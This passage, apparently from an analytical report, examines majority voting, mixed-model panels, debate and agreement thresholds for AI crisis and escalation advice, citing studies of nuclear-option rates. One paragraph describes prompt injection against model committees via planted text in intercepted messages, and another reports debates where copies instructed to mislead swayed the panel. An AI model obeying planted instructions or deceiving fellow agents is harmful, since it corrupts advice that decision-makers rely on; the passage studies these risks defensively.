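Bahuguna's data suggest one reason is that samples that disagreed with the winning answer looked as certain as the rest. In those samples, Qwen typically gave its chosen letter a probability hundreds of millions of times that of the next option, apparently because its reasoning had already determined the answer.

Another possible fix is to keep the vote but override it when further responses favor a different answer. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested this on 150 competition-mathematics questions with three open reasoning models. They first took a majority vote over 16 samples from each model. They then collected eight more responses and overrode the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer, testing minimums of five, six, seven and eight. They counted rescues (wrong answers made right) separately from regressions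 (right answers made wrong).

The first vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect judge choosing among the samples would have failed in most of these cases. Eight more rounds of reasoning by the same model seldom changed the result, and never did when the rule required seven or eight to agree. Having the model write programs and then running them worked better. With an agreement threshold of six, this corrected 2.59 wrong answers per 100 cases and overturned no right ones.

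No program computes whether to threaten a strike, but some claims in crisis advice can be checked outside the model, such as a flight time, a treaty deadline or the number of missiles a state is said to have left. Ma and Zhang's results suggest that a builder with money for eight more model calls would do better to spend it on such checks than on more answers from the same model, though nobody has tried this with crisis advice.

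### What carries over to crisis advice

As more answers are sampled, the vote converges on the model's most common answer in crisis advice just as in other tasks, because this is arithmetic and holds whether or not there is a correct answer. The accuracy gains don't fully carry over, because jury theorems apply only to decisions that can be correct or incorrect by some external standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "correctness-apt". Whether a radar track is a missile meets that condition, but whether the government should threaten retaliation meets it only if there is a fact about which course is best. Even then, nobody can observe what the other courses would have led to. Two sensible advisers who agree on every fact may still differ because one accepts more risk to protect an ally.

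Bad crisis advice is also probably less varied than wrong answers in open mathematics, which can be any number. With reasoning off, two wrong answers from Althoubi's smaller model matched 14% of the time on AIME and 65% on GPQA Diamond, which has only three wrong options per question. A crisis menu with five options is much more like GPQA Diamond. If training has biased a model towards force, or towards caution where force is needed, its samples will share that bias.

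Voting over many answers from one model can show more reliably what that model tends to recommend for a given prompt, but not whether the advice is good. It makes users less likely to act on an unusual answer, and it helps planners comparing two versions of a scenario judge whether a change in the advice came from chance.

### Near ties and the wording of the prompt

Steadier answers to one prompt can also mean less steady answers to a crisis. Suppose that two officers describe the same situation in different words, and that the model recommends a strike in 48% of samples for the first wording and 52% for the second. A four-point difference is small. Voting makes it much larger:

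| Samples in each vote | Strike wins, first wording | Strike wins, second wording | The officers get different advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 52% | 50% |
| 25 | 42% | 58% | 51% |
| 101 | 34% | 66% | 55% |
| 1,001 | 10% | 90% | 82% |

With 1,001 samples per vote, each officer can repeat the question and nearly always get the same reply, so each has good reason to think the system is stable, even though the officers will usually disagree with each other. When the chance that a single sample gives a particular answer is close to 50%, a vote over $n$ samples multiplies a small difference in that chance between wordings by about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, or roughly eight for 101 samples.

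Away from a tie, voting reduces the effect of wording. If the two wordings led the model to recommend a strike 60% and 64% of the time, 101-sample votes would recommend it about 98% and 99.8% of the time, cutting the difference from 4 percentage points to about 2. Whether voting helps with wording therefore depends on how often different wordings put different answers in the lead. Close contests don't seem rare in crisis advice. On about a third of the escalation prompts in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, no option received more than three of the five votes. Shrivastava and colleagues found in 2024 that rewording alone can change the substance of this kind of advice, so a builder should expect some wordings to fall on each side of a tie.

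The obvious response is to vote across rewordings. The system writes many versions of the prompt, samples an answer to each and counts all the answers together. The vote then converges on the answer with the highest average probability across the versions, so no single officer's phrasing decides the result. In the example above, with equal numbers of each wording, the average is exactly 50%. The result is then decided by chance, but the user can at least see that from the even count.

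The result can also depend on how the system combines answers across wordings. Suppose the model recommends a strike 55% of the time under six of ten wordings and 35% of the time under the other four. If the system takes a majority vote over many samples for each wording and then a vote among the ten winners, the strike wins six to four. If it pools all the samples, the strike gets 47% of the vote and loses. Pooling is probably the better default, because the first method treats a narrow lead within a wording as unanimous.

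Voting across several wordings of a question makes the result depend on whoever chose the wordings instead of on a single phrase. If the set emphasizes the enemy's preparations, the average answer will shift towards force. Voting is still an improvement over using one wording if the builder fixes the set before the crisis and has people with different views check that every version states the same facts. Votes from versions that change the facts or the country being advised should not be counted with the rest, because the model is then answering a different question.

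There is little direct evidence for voting across different prompts. Wang and colleagues compared it with ordinary sampling on LaMDA-137B, an older Google model that scored 17.1% on GSM8K with a single answer. A vote across three sets of worked examples reached 18.6%, and a vote across 40 orderings of the same examples reached 19.2%. A vote across 40 samples from one prompt reached 27.7%. However, each prompt in the first two votes produced only one answer, at temperature zero, and the prompts varied the examples but not the wording of the question. The experiment also measured only accuracy, so it provides little evidence about whether answers stay the same when a question is reworded.

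Bahuguna summarises a 2026 study in which another team, whose first author is also called Zhang, reworded financial questions without changing their meaning. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were right about nine times in ten. Of all the errors, 60% came on questions where the models were at least 80% consistent across versions, and in more than three-quarters of those the wrong answer was identical in every version. Voting across reworded questions can therefore filter out advice that depends on a particular phrase, but not a preference that the model shows under every phrasing.

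### Lowering the temperature instead

A cheaper way to get steadier advice is to lower the temperature and ask once. Elbaum and Panter tested its effect on escalation in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, using Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training. Eight copies of the model each played a nation for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation, and after each day a language model summarised events for the next turn. The researchers ran ten simulations at each setting:

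| Temperature | Average escalation score per nation | Change from temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |

The scores also varied less at the lowest temperature, ranging from about 1 to 5, compared with about 1 to 12 at the highest. Rewriting the prompt had a larger effect than either temperature change. At temperature 1, an instruction to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut the average score by 57%, to 2.76.

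This result does not support voting, because a low temperature can make a model's advice milder while voting makes the same model's advice more forceful. Both methods favour likelier choices, but temperature acts on every token, including those in the reasoning, while voting acts only on the final answers. Suppose that a model opens with a diplomatic assessment 55% of the time and a military one 45% of the time. After the diplomatic opening, it recommends holding fire in 40% of cases, a strike in 35% and a threat in 25%. After the military opening, it always recommends a strike. If each of these choices is a single token, a temperature near zero gives the diplomatic opening and then "hold fire". At temperature 1, 64% of samples recommend a strike, so a vote over many samples returns a strike.

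The scores are also averages, whereas a vote returns the most common choice. If a model takes an action worth 10 points in 60% of samples and one worth 0 in the rest, its average is 6, and voting raises it to nearly 10. Voting lowers the average only when the most common action is milder than average. Mistral-7B's low scores at temperature 0.01 make it plausible that voting would lower its average in this game, but Elbaum and Panter didn't test voting or report which actions would have won.

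In the wargame, each day's actions shape the next day's prompt for all eight nations. If one nation makes fewer random threats, the others have less to respond to, so a small change in behaviour on the first day could grow over two weeks. Some of the 48% may come from this feedback, which wouldn't occur when someone asks for a single recommendation.

Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature because such simple measures achieve so much. Their evidence for this is narrow, since it comes from one small model in one neutral scenario, and they partly acknowledge this by calling for tests on other models. They also describe an earlier study in which models differed widely in how readily they escalated, even though all ran at temperature zero. Lowering the temperature makes a model give its typical answers more consistently, which helps only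 if those answers are restrained.

Lowering the temperature takes less compute, since it needs one model call where a vote might need 25 or 101. But an officer who receives one answer at temperature 0.01 can't tell whether the same model at temperature 1 would have given it in 95% of samples or in 35%, whereas a voting system that keeps its counts can show the difference.

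## Panels of different models

Voting over many answers from one model cannot correct a mistake that the model makes most of the time. A panel of different models might, because a model from another developer may not share the mistake. If three models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, their majority answer is right on 89.6%. The gain comes from questions where one model is wrong and the other two outvote it.

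That calculation relies on the jury theorem's independence assumption, which real models don't satisfy. Developers train them on much of the same public text and then adjust them with similar methods. Some questions are also misleading in themselves.

### The effective number of voters

Suppose that $N$ models each estimate a number, such as the probability of an attack. Each estimate has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $r$, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always rise and fall together. The variance of the average estimate is

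$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,[1+(N-1)r]$$

With independent errors it would be $\sigma^2/N$. The effective number of voters is how many independent voters would give the same reduction in variance as the correlated voters at hand:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

Eight voters with a correlation of 0.3 count as 8/3.1, or about 2.6, an example that Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, uses for repeated attempts at mathematics problems. Three voters with a correlation of 0.78 count as 3/2.56, or about 1.2. The effective number can never exceed $1/r$, so a larger panel soon stops helping:

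| Error correlation | 3 voters count as | 8 voters count as | 100 voters count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.78 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The formula describes the variance of an average. It doesn't give the accuracy of a majority, which can differ widely between panels with the same correlation. Suppose that two panels of three models answer four yes-or-no questions:

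| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Majority is right on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in panel A | nobody | models 1 and 2 | models 1 and 3 | models 2 and 3 | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong in panel B | model 1 | model 2 | model 3 | all three | 3 of 4 |

In both panels, every model is right half the time and no two models' errors are correlated, so the formula gives each panel three effective voters. But panel B's models mostly make their mistakes on different questions, where the vote can correct them. In panel A, mistakes come in pairs, and the two wrong models outvote the third.

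Predicting a majority's accuracy therefore takes a stronger assumption about how errors coincide. A proof in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) supposes that each model errs when a hidden, normally distributed score falls below a cutoff, and that the scores of any two models have correlation $\rho$. If each model has accuracy $\alpha$, the accuracy of the vote approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

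as the panel grows, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 70% of the time, the limit is 83% when $\rho$ is 0.3 and 72% when it is 0.78. (The correlation between the errors themselves is somewhat lower than $\rho$.) At the higher value, even an unlimited supply of models would add only two percentage points.

### How often different models make the same mistake

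Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. They used answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other 349 models and 12,032 questions. On the 71-model leaderboard, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the 349-model leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

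Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are tempting enough to attract even unrelated models. But shared origins also seem to matter. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for a common developer. A panel made up of the strongest model from each of several developers may therefore be less varied than it looks. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

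The 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The $r$ in the formula for effective voters also depends on how often both are wrong, so the 60% can't be used as $r$.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured a correlation that does fit the formula, on a task closer to crisis work. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) gave probabilities for 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Some models had probably seen some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions on which all three were suspiciously certain and correct. The average correlation was then 0.78, which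 makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

Spiro's description of the three models as "a single oracle with noise" overstates what the correlation between their errors shows. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will be wrong in the same direction, so some of the correlation would appear even among forecasters with nothing in common. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. The better evidence of a shared flaw is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts leaves an overestimate of 11 points. A panel of models with the same tendency would exaggerate the chance of an attack regardless of its size.

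*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of one model with different models. Four small open models chose between a true and a false answer to questions from TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. Errors correlated at 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At those correlations, ten copies of one model would count as 1.4 independent voters, and ten different models as 2.2. Samples from one model are independent once the question is fixed, as the previous section explained, but their errors correlate across questions because copies tend to fail together on the questions the model finds hard.

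In a simulated market where copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% as the number of traders rose from 5 to 40, while a single copy scored 70.2%. Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation between runs of the same model to preference optimisation, which trains a model to be more likely to produce answers people prefer. In one family of open models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger. Questions built around misconceptions probably inflate all these figures, as the researchers acknowledge, but the comparison still suggests that adding a second model helps more than adding another copy of the first.

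### Comparing a panel with its best member

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* shows how correlated errors weakened a vote of 15 models. The researchers asked each model 305 legal questions with four options, at temperature zero. The majority was right on 84.3%, and the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority did not always choose that answer. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

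Some of that agreement came from faulty questions. A few of the hardest referred to documents that the models hadn't received, and one contained an error. The researchers conclude that majority voting "does not help", which is true only compared with the top models. The vote beat 11 of the 15 members and was about ten points above their average accuracy of 74.6%. A builder who knows which model is best should use it, but one who would otherwise pick a model at random gains a lot from the vote.

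In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026; not the Kim who led the leaderboard study) tested every possible trio from a pool of 30 models on general-knowledge questions. The trio's vote beat its best member in only 10% of the 4,060 trios. In practice, nobody knows for certain which member will do best on new questions. When Kim picked the best member using half the questions and compared it with the trio's vote on the other half, the vote won in 19% of trios. Both rates may be too low, because the analysis excluded 144 of the 500 questions because at least one model's answer was unreadable, and the models disagreed more on those questions.

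Even when its members' errors are uncorrelated, a panel fails to beat its best member if the others are much weaker. If one model is right 90% of the time, two others are right 70% of the time, and all three err independently, the majority is right 86.8% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the stronger one when it is right. Correlation between the weaker models makes this worse, and *RAL2M* (2026) warns of this danger in automated customer-service systems.

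For the same reason, disagreement alone is a poor guide to choosing members. For any two models,

$$1 - \text{average accuracy} = \text{share both get wrong} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share only one gets wrong})$$

Two models can disagree often because one of them is inaccurate. In Kim's data, trios of models that disagreed more tended to gain less from voting. After adjusting for the models' accuracy, Kim found that trios with fewer shared errors gained somewhat more. A builder should therefore look for similarly accurate models that get different questions wrong, which requires an answer key.

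### Where mixing helped

Studies of successful mixtures fit this account. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) analyzed 767,520 multiple-choice answers and a set of digital-forensics tasks. It found that roughly equal weights worked best when the models were nearly equal in skill and had complementary strengths. The models in the most accurate forensic pair differed widely in skill, and mixing them helped only when the weaker one had between a twelfth and a sixth of the weight.

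*Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) describes a panel of three models that judge whether products match a shopper's search. Two are language models that generate text, and the third, ModernBERT, was built to compare two texts directly. ModernBERT disagreed with one of the text-generating models, Llama-3-8b, on 14% of test cases overall, ranging from 4% on the task with the most obvious word matches to 27% on a more abstract one. The researchers credit these differences with letting two models correct the third. The models now used for crisis advice are mostly large and share the same general design, so a crisis panel will seldom have this much variety.

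A panel can also be harder to manipulate. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, committees of models made automated judging more resistant to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a text that a model will read. If most members agree on a verdict and keep it when the planted text is added, the result of the vote doesn't change, however the others react. This protection fails if the same text fools most members. A crisis adviser that reads foreign broadcasts or intercepted messages could face such attacks, so resistance to them may be a better reason to use a mixed panel than accuracy.

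Giving one model several roles or methods is cheaper than buying several models. In Begin and colleagues' market, assigning ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, cut the error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, a change within the margin of error. Nitarach tested mixtures of problem-solving strategies on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. The model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs with the usual prompt, and 40, 40 and 38 with three different mixtures. A smaller model from the same developer averaged 31 with the usual prompt.

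Nitarach's explanation for the lack of improvement, that the attempts already had negatively correlated errors, doesn't hold up. The formula used to estimate the correlation returns $-1/(N-1)$ for any problem with some right and some wrong answers among $N$ attempts, so the negative values reflect only the number of attempts, not anything about the model. The test scores don't depend on that formula, but each mixture ran only once, and scores from ordinary runs of the usual prompt ranged from 34 to 42. The scores show that the strength of the model mattered more than the variety of prompts, but not whether variety has a small effect.

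### How membership decides the verdict

Models on a panel differ in what they tend to recommend in a crisis as well as in how often they are wrong. Jensen and colleagues compared eight models and found a statistically significant difference in escalation advice between 27 of the 28 possible pairs. Nuclear-option rates ran from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu AI's GLM, both Chinese models. The range was wider when the models advised North Korea, from 14% for Claude to 55% for GLM.

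Grouping the benchmark's answers into its three tiers gives these averages:

| Model | No escalation | Conventional threat or force | Nuclear threat or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45.5% | 44.6% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek | 37.9% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| ERNIE | 55.4% | 36.3% | 8.3% |
| Gemini | 57.8% | 29.0% | 13.2% |
| GLM | 32.4% | 44.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT | 36.4% | 48.5% | 15.1% |
| Llama | 40.0% | 50.3% | 9.7% |
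| Qwen | 45.2% | 39.3% | 15.5% |

If every model answered a crisis with these probabilities and cast one vote for its most common tier, a panel of Claude, ERNIE, Gemini, GPT and Llama would vote 3 to 2 for no escalation. Replacing ERNIE with GLM in the same crisis would change the result to 3 to 2 for conventional action.

Pooling all the answers, instead of giving each model one vote, doesn't prevent the reversal. With ERNIE on the panel, 47% of the answers favor no escalation and 42% favor conventional action. With GLM instead, 42.4% favor no escalation and 43.4% favor conventional action. When each model gets one vote, 28 of the 56 possible five-model panels drawn from the eight models recommend no escalation, and the other 28 recommend conventional action.

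The averages don't describe any single prompt, so the example can't show how often a replacement would matter. The result also depends on how the options are grouped. If models choose among the five original options, "no escalation" is the most common answer for each of the eight models, so every panel returns it. Someone who controls both the categories and the membership has a great deal of control over the advice.

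Choosing members for their restraint is also hard. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, while Claude never did. No escalation was the most common tier for Claude, ERNIE, Gemini and Qwen, but three of these four declined to cooperate on arms control more often than they agreed. A panel chosen for caution in a crisis would thus lean against arms-control agreements. Models also differed less outside escalation. Only 10 of 28 pairs differed significantly on arms control, 5 on non-proliferation and none on proliferation. A builder has to examine membership separately for each type of question.

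Purchasing rules may determine which models are on the panel before anyone considers these differences. Four of the eight models come from American developers and four from Chinese ones, and a defence ministry might well refuse one group or the other. The American models have an average nuclear-option rate of 12%, and the Chinese models 17%. Jensen and colleagues decline to attribute the models' behaviour to national origin, since ERNIE is Chinese and had the lowest rate. Even so, a purchasing rule about origin would change the panel's advice. If the verdict depends on one member, the user should know which one, and can find out by removing each member in turn and recounting.

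### Equal and weighted votes

When right answers exist, a builder can give more accurate models more weight. For independent voters on a yes-or-no question, the best weight for a voter with accuracy $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In the earlier example, the model with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20 and each model with 70% accuracy gets 0.85. The two weaker models have a combined weight of 1.69, which is too little to outvote the stronger one, so the best rule for this panel is to follow the stronger model alone.

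Crisis recommendations provide no accuracy scores to put into that formula, and substitutes can go badly wrong. Weighting models by their scores on the Colombian law test would give the most weight to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which recommended nuclear use most often in the benchmark. Knowing the law well doesn't make a model's advice on escalation right. Weighting by consistency would favour the same model, because it gave identical answers in all five runs more often than any other. Weighting models by how often they agree with the rest would favour the largest group of similar models.

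Equal weights avoid these problems and are easy to explain. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* uses them partly because they need no calibration data. But equal weighting treats related models as if their views were independent. If three of five members are versions of one developer's model, that developer controls the majority. One remedy is to give each developer a single vote and divide it among its models, though this doesn't help when different developers' models make the same mistakes.

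Weights are easier to defend for factual parts of the advice. A ministry can record each model's forecasts of troop movements or estimates of missile ranges, check them later, and give more weight to the models with better records. Weighting votes on whether to threaten or concede expresses a preference about risk, so a person with authority over policy should set those weights openly before the crisis or leave the votes equal.

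### Panels that debate

Instead of answering separately, the members of a panel can debate. Each member reads the others' answers and may revise its own, usually over several rounds, before a final vote. Debate is meant to help members find one another's mistakes.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested how much the discussion adds. They ran five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions, covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense, and compared a plain vote on the first answers with votes after two, three or five rounds of debate. The debates took three forms. Copies could read everyone's answers, read only some of them, or receive a new answer that a central copy had written from the group's replies. The table gives average accuracy, using the best number of rounds for each form of debate:

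| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Plain vote of five | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate, each copy reads all the others | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, each copy reads some of the others | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate through a central copy | 66.7% | 60.9% |

Debate usually beat a single copy but not a vote on the copies' initial answers. When every copy read all the others, average accuracy fell as the debate went on. Voting's lead over debate is less general than the averages suggest. For Qwen, the lead came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six sets, the debate in which all copies read one another was ahead by 0.2 percentage points. For Llama, voting still led when arithmetic was excluded. Choi and colleagues also tested a larger version of Qwen on two of the sets, and the vote matched or beat every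 debate, by as much as 14 percentage points on school mathematics.

They offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each member starts with a degree of belief in every possible answer. After reading the others' replies, it adds one count to an answer for each member who gave it. If the others are on average as likely to be right as this member is, the round does not change its expected belief in the correct answer, a property that makes the process a martingale. Individual debates can move members towards the correct answer or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average.

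A debate can therefore make the final vote worse even if each member's accuracy stays the same. As in the earlier five-sample vote, five independent members who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If discussion brings them all to the same answer without changing how often each is right, the majority is right only 60% of the time, because members who all agree can't outvote each other's mistakes.

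The proof assumes that members react only to how many others gave each answer. It leaves out their reasons, so it can't rule out that a good argument would help. Some results suggest that debate sometimes helps. When Choi and colleagues gave the copies different roles, including doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and voting scored 82.4%. But on school mathematics, with a similar mix of roles, voting scored 93.7% and debate 89.0%. Begin and colleagues found that debate among ten copies of Llama, one of them instructed to mislead the rest, scored 74.0% on TruthfulQA, while a single copy scored 70.2%.

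That result reversed as the number of misleading members grew. With nine misleading members and one honest one, debate scored 44.0%, while the market, in which members placed bets without exchanging arguments, scored 59.6%. Persuasive false claims spread through the discussion faster than the honest member could correct them. The instructions made this an extreme case, but a panel whose members had all read the same planted document could behave similarly.

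Some evidence suggests that models also conform when there is no attacker. Choi and colleagues cite earlier research in which debating models often settled on the majority's opinion even when it was a common misconception. In their own tests, they changed the rules so that a member kept its answer if it matched the previous majority, or sometimes switched to the majority's answer. This raised the average score of Qwen's debates to about 76%, just below the plain vote. Following the majority helps when the majority is usually right, as it was on most of these tests, but nobody can check whether it is usually right about crisis advice.

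### A chair that writes the summary

Many designs add a chair, a model that reads the panel's answers and writes a single recommendation. The debates through a central copy are the closest test of this, and they did worst. For both models, these debates averaged a lower score than one copy working alone. On arithmetic, Qwen scored between 43% and 55% with a central copy and 81% without a panel. These were small models, and a stronger chair would probably make fewer blunders. But even a strong chair can overrule the other models, which removes much of the reason for having a panel.

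A chair may also favour mistakes that it shares. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, the grader overrated less accurate models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This effect was greater for models from the grader's own developer. The grader underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own were wrong. A chair summarises rather than grades, but it faces the same difficulty when it must decide which member has the better argument.

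It is safer to have ordinary software count the recommendations and to use the chair only to describe the reasons. If possible, the chair should come from a different developer than any of the members, and the members' original answers should stay attached to the summary. Otherwise the summary can hide a 3-to-2 split and support only one side.

### One model playing a whole team

Some simulations have a single model write the dialogue of an entire team. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared such teams with real ones. In the study, 214 national-security experts in 48 teams played a wargame about a US–China crisis near the Taiwan Strait. Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, played the same game. In each run, one model wrote a discussion among six invented advisers and then chose from 21 actions over two moves.

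The invented advisers had names and biographies, but they made short statements, seldom disagreed and hardly responded to one another. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony", and it persisted when the instructions stressed that the advisers had to reach agreement through discussion. Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist, or every adviser as an aggressive sociopath, made no statistically significant difference to the team's choices.

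Models that wrote a discussion first chose more aggressive actions, and more actions in total, than models that stated the team's actions directly. Longer discussions made passive choices, such as holding fire without presidential approval, less likely. Discussion brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams' level of aggression, while GPT-4o tended to exceed it. The aggression score was the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones, so part of the increase could come from choosing more actions.

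These models are old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better ones to write less farcical discussions. The more lasting problem is that one model wrote every part. A transcript in which six advisers agree is one sample, and a system that counted it as six votes would wrongly report a unanimous panel. For the same reason, the experiment gives no direct evidence about polarisation among different models. But it shows that adding a discussion can move crisis advice towards force, so a builder should compare the advice with and without one.

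### Information gained and independence lost

Discussion is most useful when members know different things. Suppose an attack has a prior probability of 10%, and three separate warnings have arrived, each three times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. Each of three panel members sees a different warning. By Bayes' rule, each puts the probability at 25%, and the panel votes 3 to 0 that no attack is coming. If the members share their warnings, the probability rises to 75% and the vote reverses. Plain voting fails here because it combines the members' conclusions without pooling their evidence.

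Now suppose that all three members have read the same warning. The correct probability is 25%, but a member who hears two colleagues mention a warning and counts each mention as new evidence will also reach 75%. The exchange that corrected the panel in the earlier case now misleads it. A panel of language models is usually in this situation, because the builder sends every member the same prompt. Its members can still point out errors in one another's reasoning, but they have no separate evidence to contribute.

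Discussion also changes what the final count means. If it raises the correlation between five members' errors from 0.4 to 0.9, the panel goes from being equivalent to 1.9 independent voters to 1.1. A panel that moves from a 3 to 2 split to a 5 to 0 vote may look much more certain without having gained any information.

A builder who wants both benefits can have each model answer privately, record the count, and then share the facts and objections with their original sources, without revealing who voted for what. The models then answer privately again. If the vote changes, a person can look for the fact or argument that changed it. If there isn't one, the change is probably due to conformity, and the first count better reflects how divided the panel was.

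## Rules that withhold advice without enough agreement

A panel needs a rule for how many votes an answer must get before it becomes advice. A simple majority requires more than half the members to support an answer, a supermajority requires a larger share, such as four of five, and unanimity requires every member. A single-member veto lets any one member block an answer. On a yes-or-no question, a veto is the same as unanimity, but with more options the two can differ. If three members choose sanctions and two choose a hotline, unanimity blocks the sanctions, while a veto blocks them only if one of the two hotline supporters objects when asked directly.

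Each rule can produce false alarms and missed dangers. Suppose that five members judge whether an attack is coming. Each one warns 80% of the time when it is and 10% of the time when it isn't, and their errors are independent:

| Votes needed for a warning | False alarm when no attack is coming | No warning when an attack is coming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 5 (simple majority) | 0.9% | 5.8% |
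| 4 of 5 (supermajority) | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity or veto) | 0.001% | 67% |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates false alarms but misses two attacks in three. If members' errors were correlated, the rates in every row would be closer to those of a single member, which are 10% for false alarms and 20% for missed attacks.

Engineers face the same choice with systems that shut down a plant when sensors detect danger. Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems* explains that requiring two channels to agree reduces needless shutdowns but makes a failure to act more likely. Gas turbines and compressors commonly use a two-of-three rule. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* measured the trade-off with language models selecting papers for a medical review. Requiring two votes instead of one to include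 a paper let in fewer irrelevant papers but missed more relevant ones.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of a mistake

A majority is often the wrong threshold when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) show in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* that a quorum, a required number of votes that may be above or below half, can do better. *Collective Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups* gives the example of a herd that flees when only a few animals react, because ignoring a predator is worse than fleeing when there is none.

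For independent members, Bayes' rule gives the best threshold. Let $\pi$ be the probability of an attack before anyone votes, $h$ the chance that a member warns when an attack is coming, and $f$ the chance that it warns when none is. If $k$ of $n$ members warn, the odds of an attack are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{h}{f}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-h}{1-f}\right)^{n-k}$$

The system should warn when these odds exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed attack. With the panel above and a 10% prior probability, the system needs three votes to warn if the two mistakes are equally harmful, one vote if a missed attack is a thousand times as harmful as a false alarm, and all five if a false alarm is a thousand times as harmful as a missed attack.

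The same panel may therefore need different rules for different outputs. One vote should be enough to trigger a warning that sends staff to recheck the radar, because a mistaken warning does little harm, but a recommendation to launch missiles should require a unanimous vote.

For a given panel, changing the agreement threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. A larger panel can reduce both. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, larger groups of radiologists made fewer mistakes of each kind, though the gains levelled off at around nine members.

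### What agreement rules caught in tests

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how accuracy changes when a panel answers only if enough members agree. Four models from different developers each solved every problem once:

| Test | Right when answering everything | At least 3 of 4 agree: answered | Right | All 4 agree: answered | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.6% | 94.2% | 98.5% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
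| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 73.4% | 71.8% | 88.8% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 45.8% | 77.7% | 55.9% | 48.0% | 70.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 36.9% | 31.3% | 69.4% | 13.1% | 76.9% |

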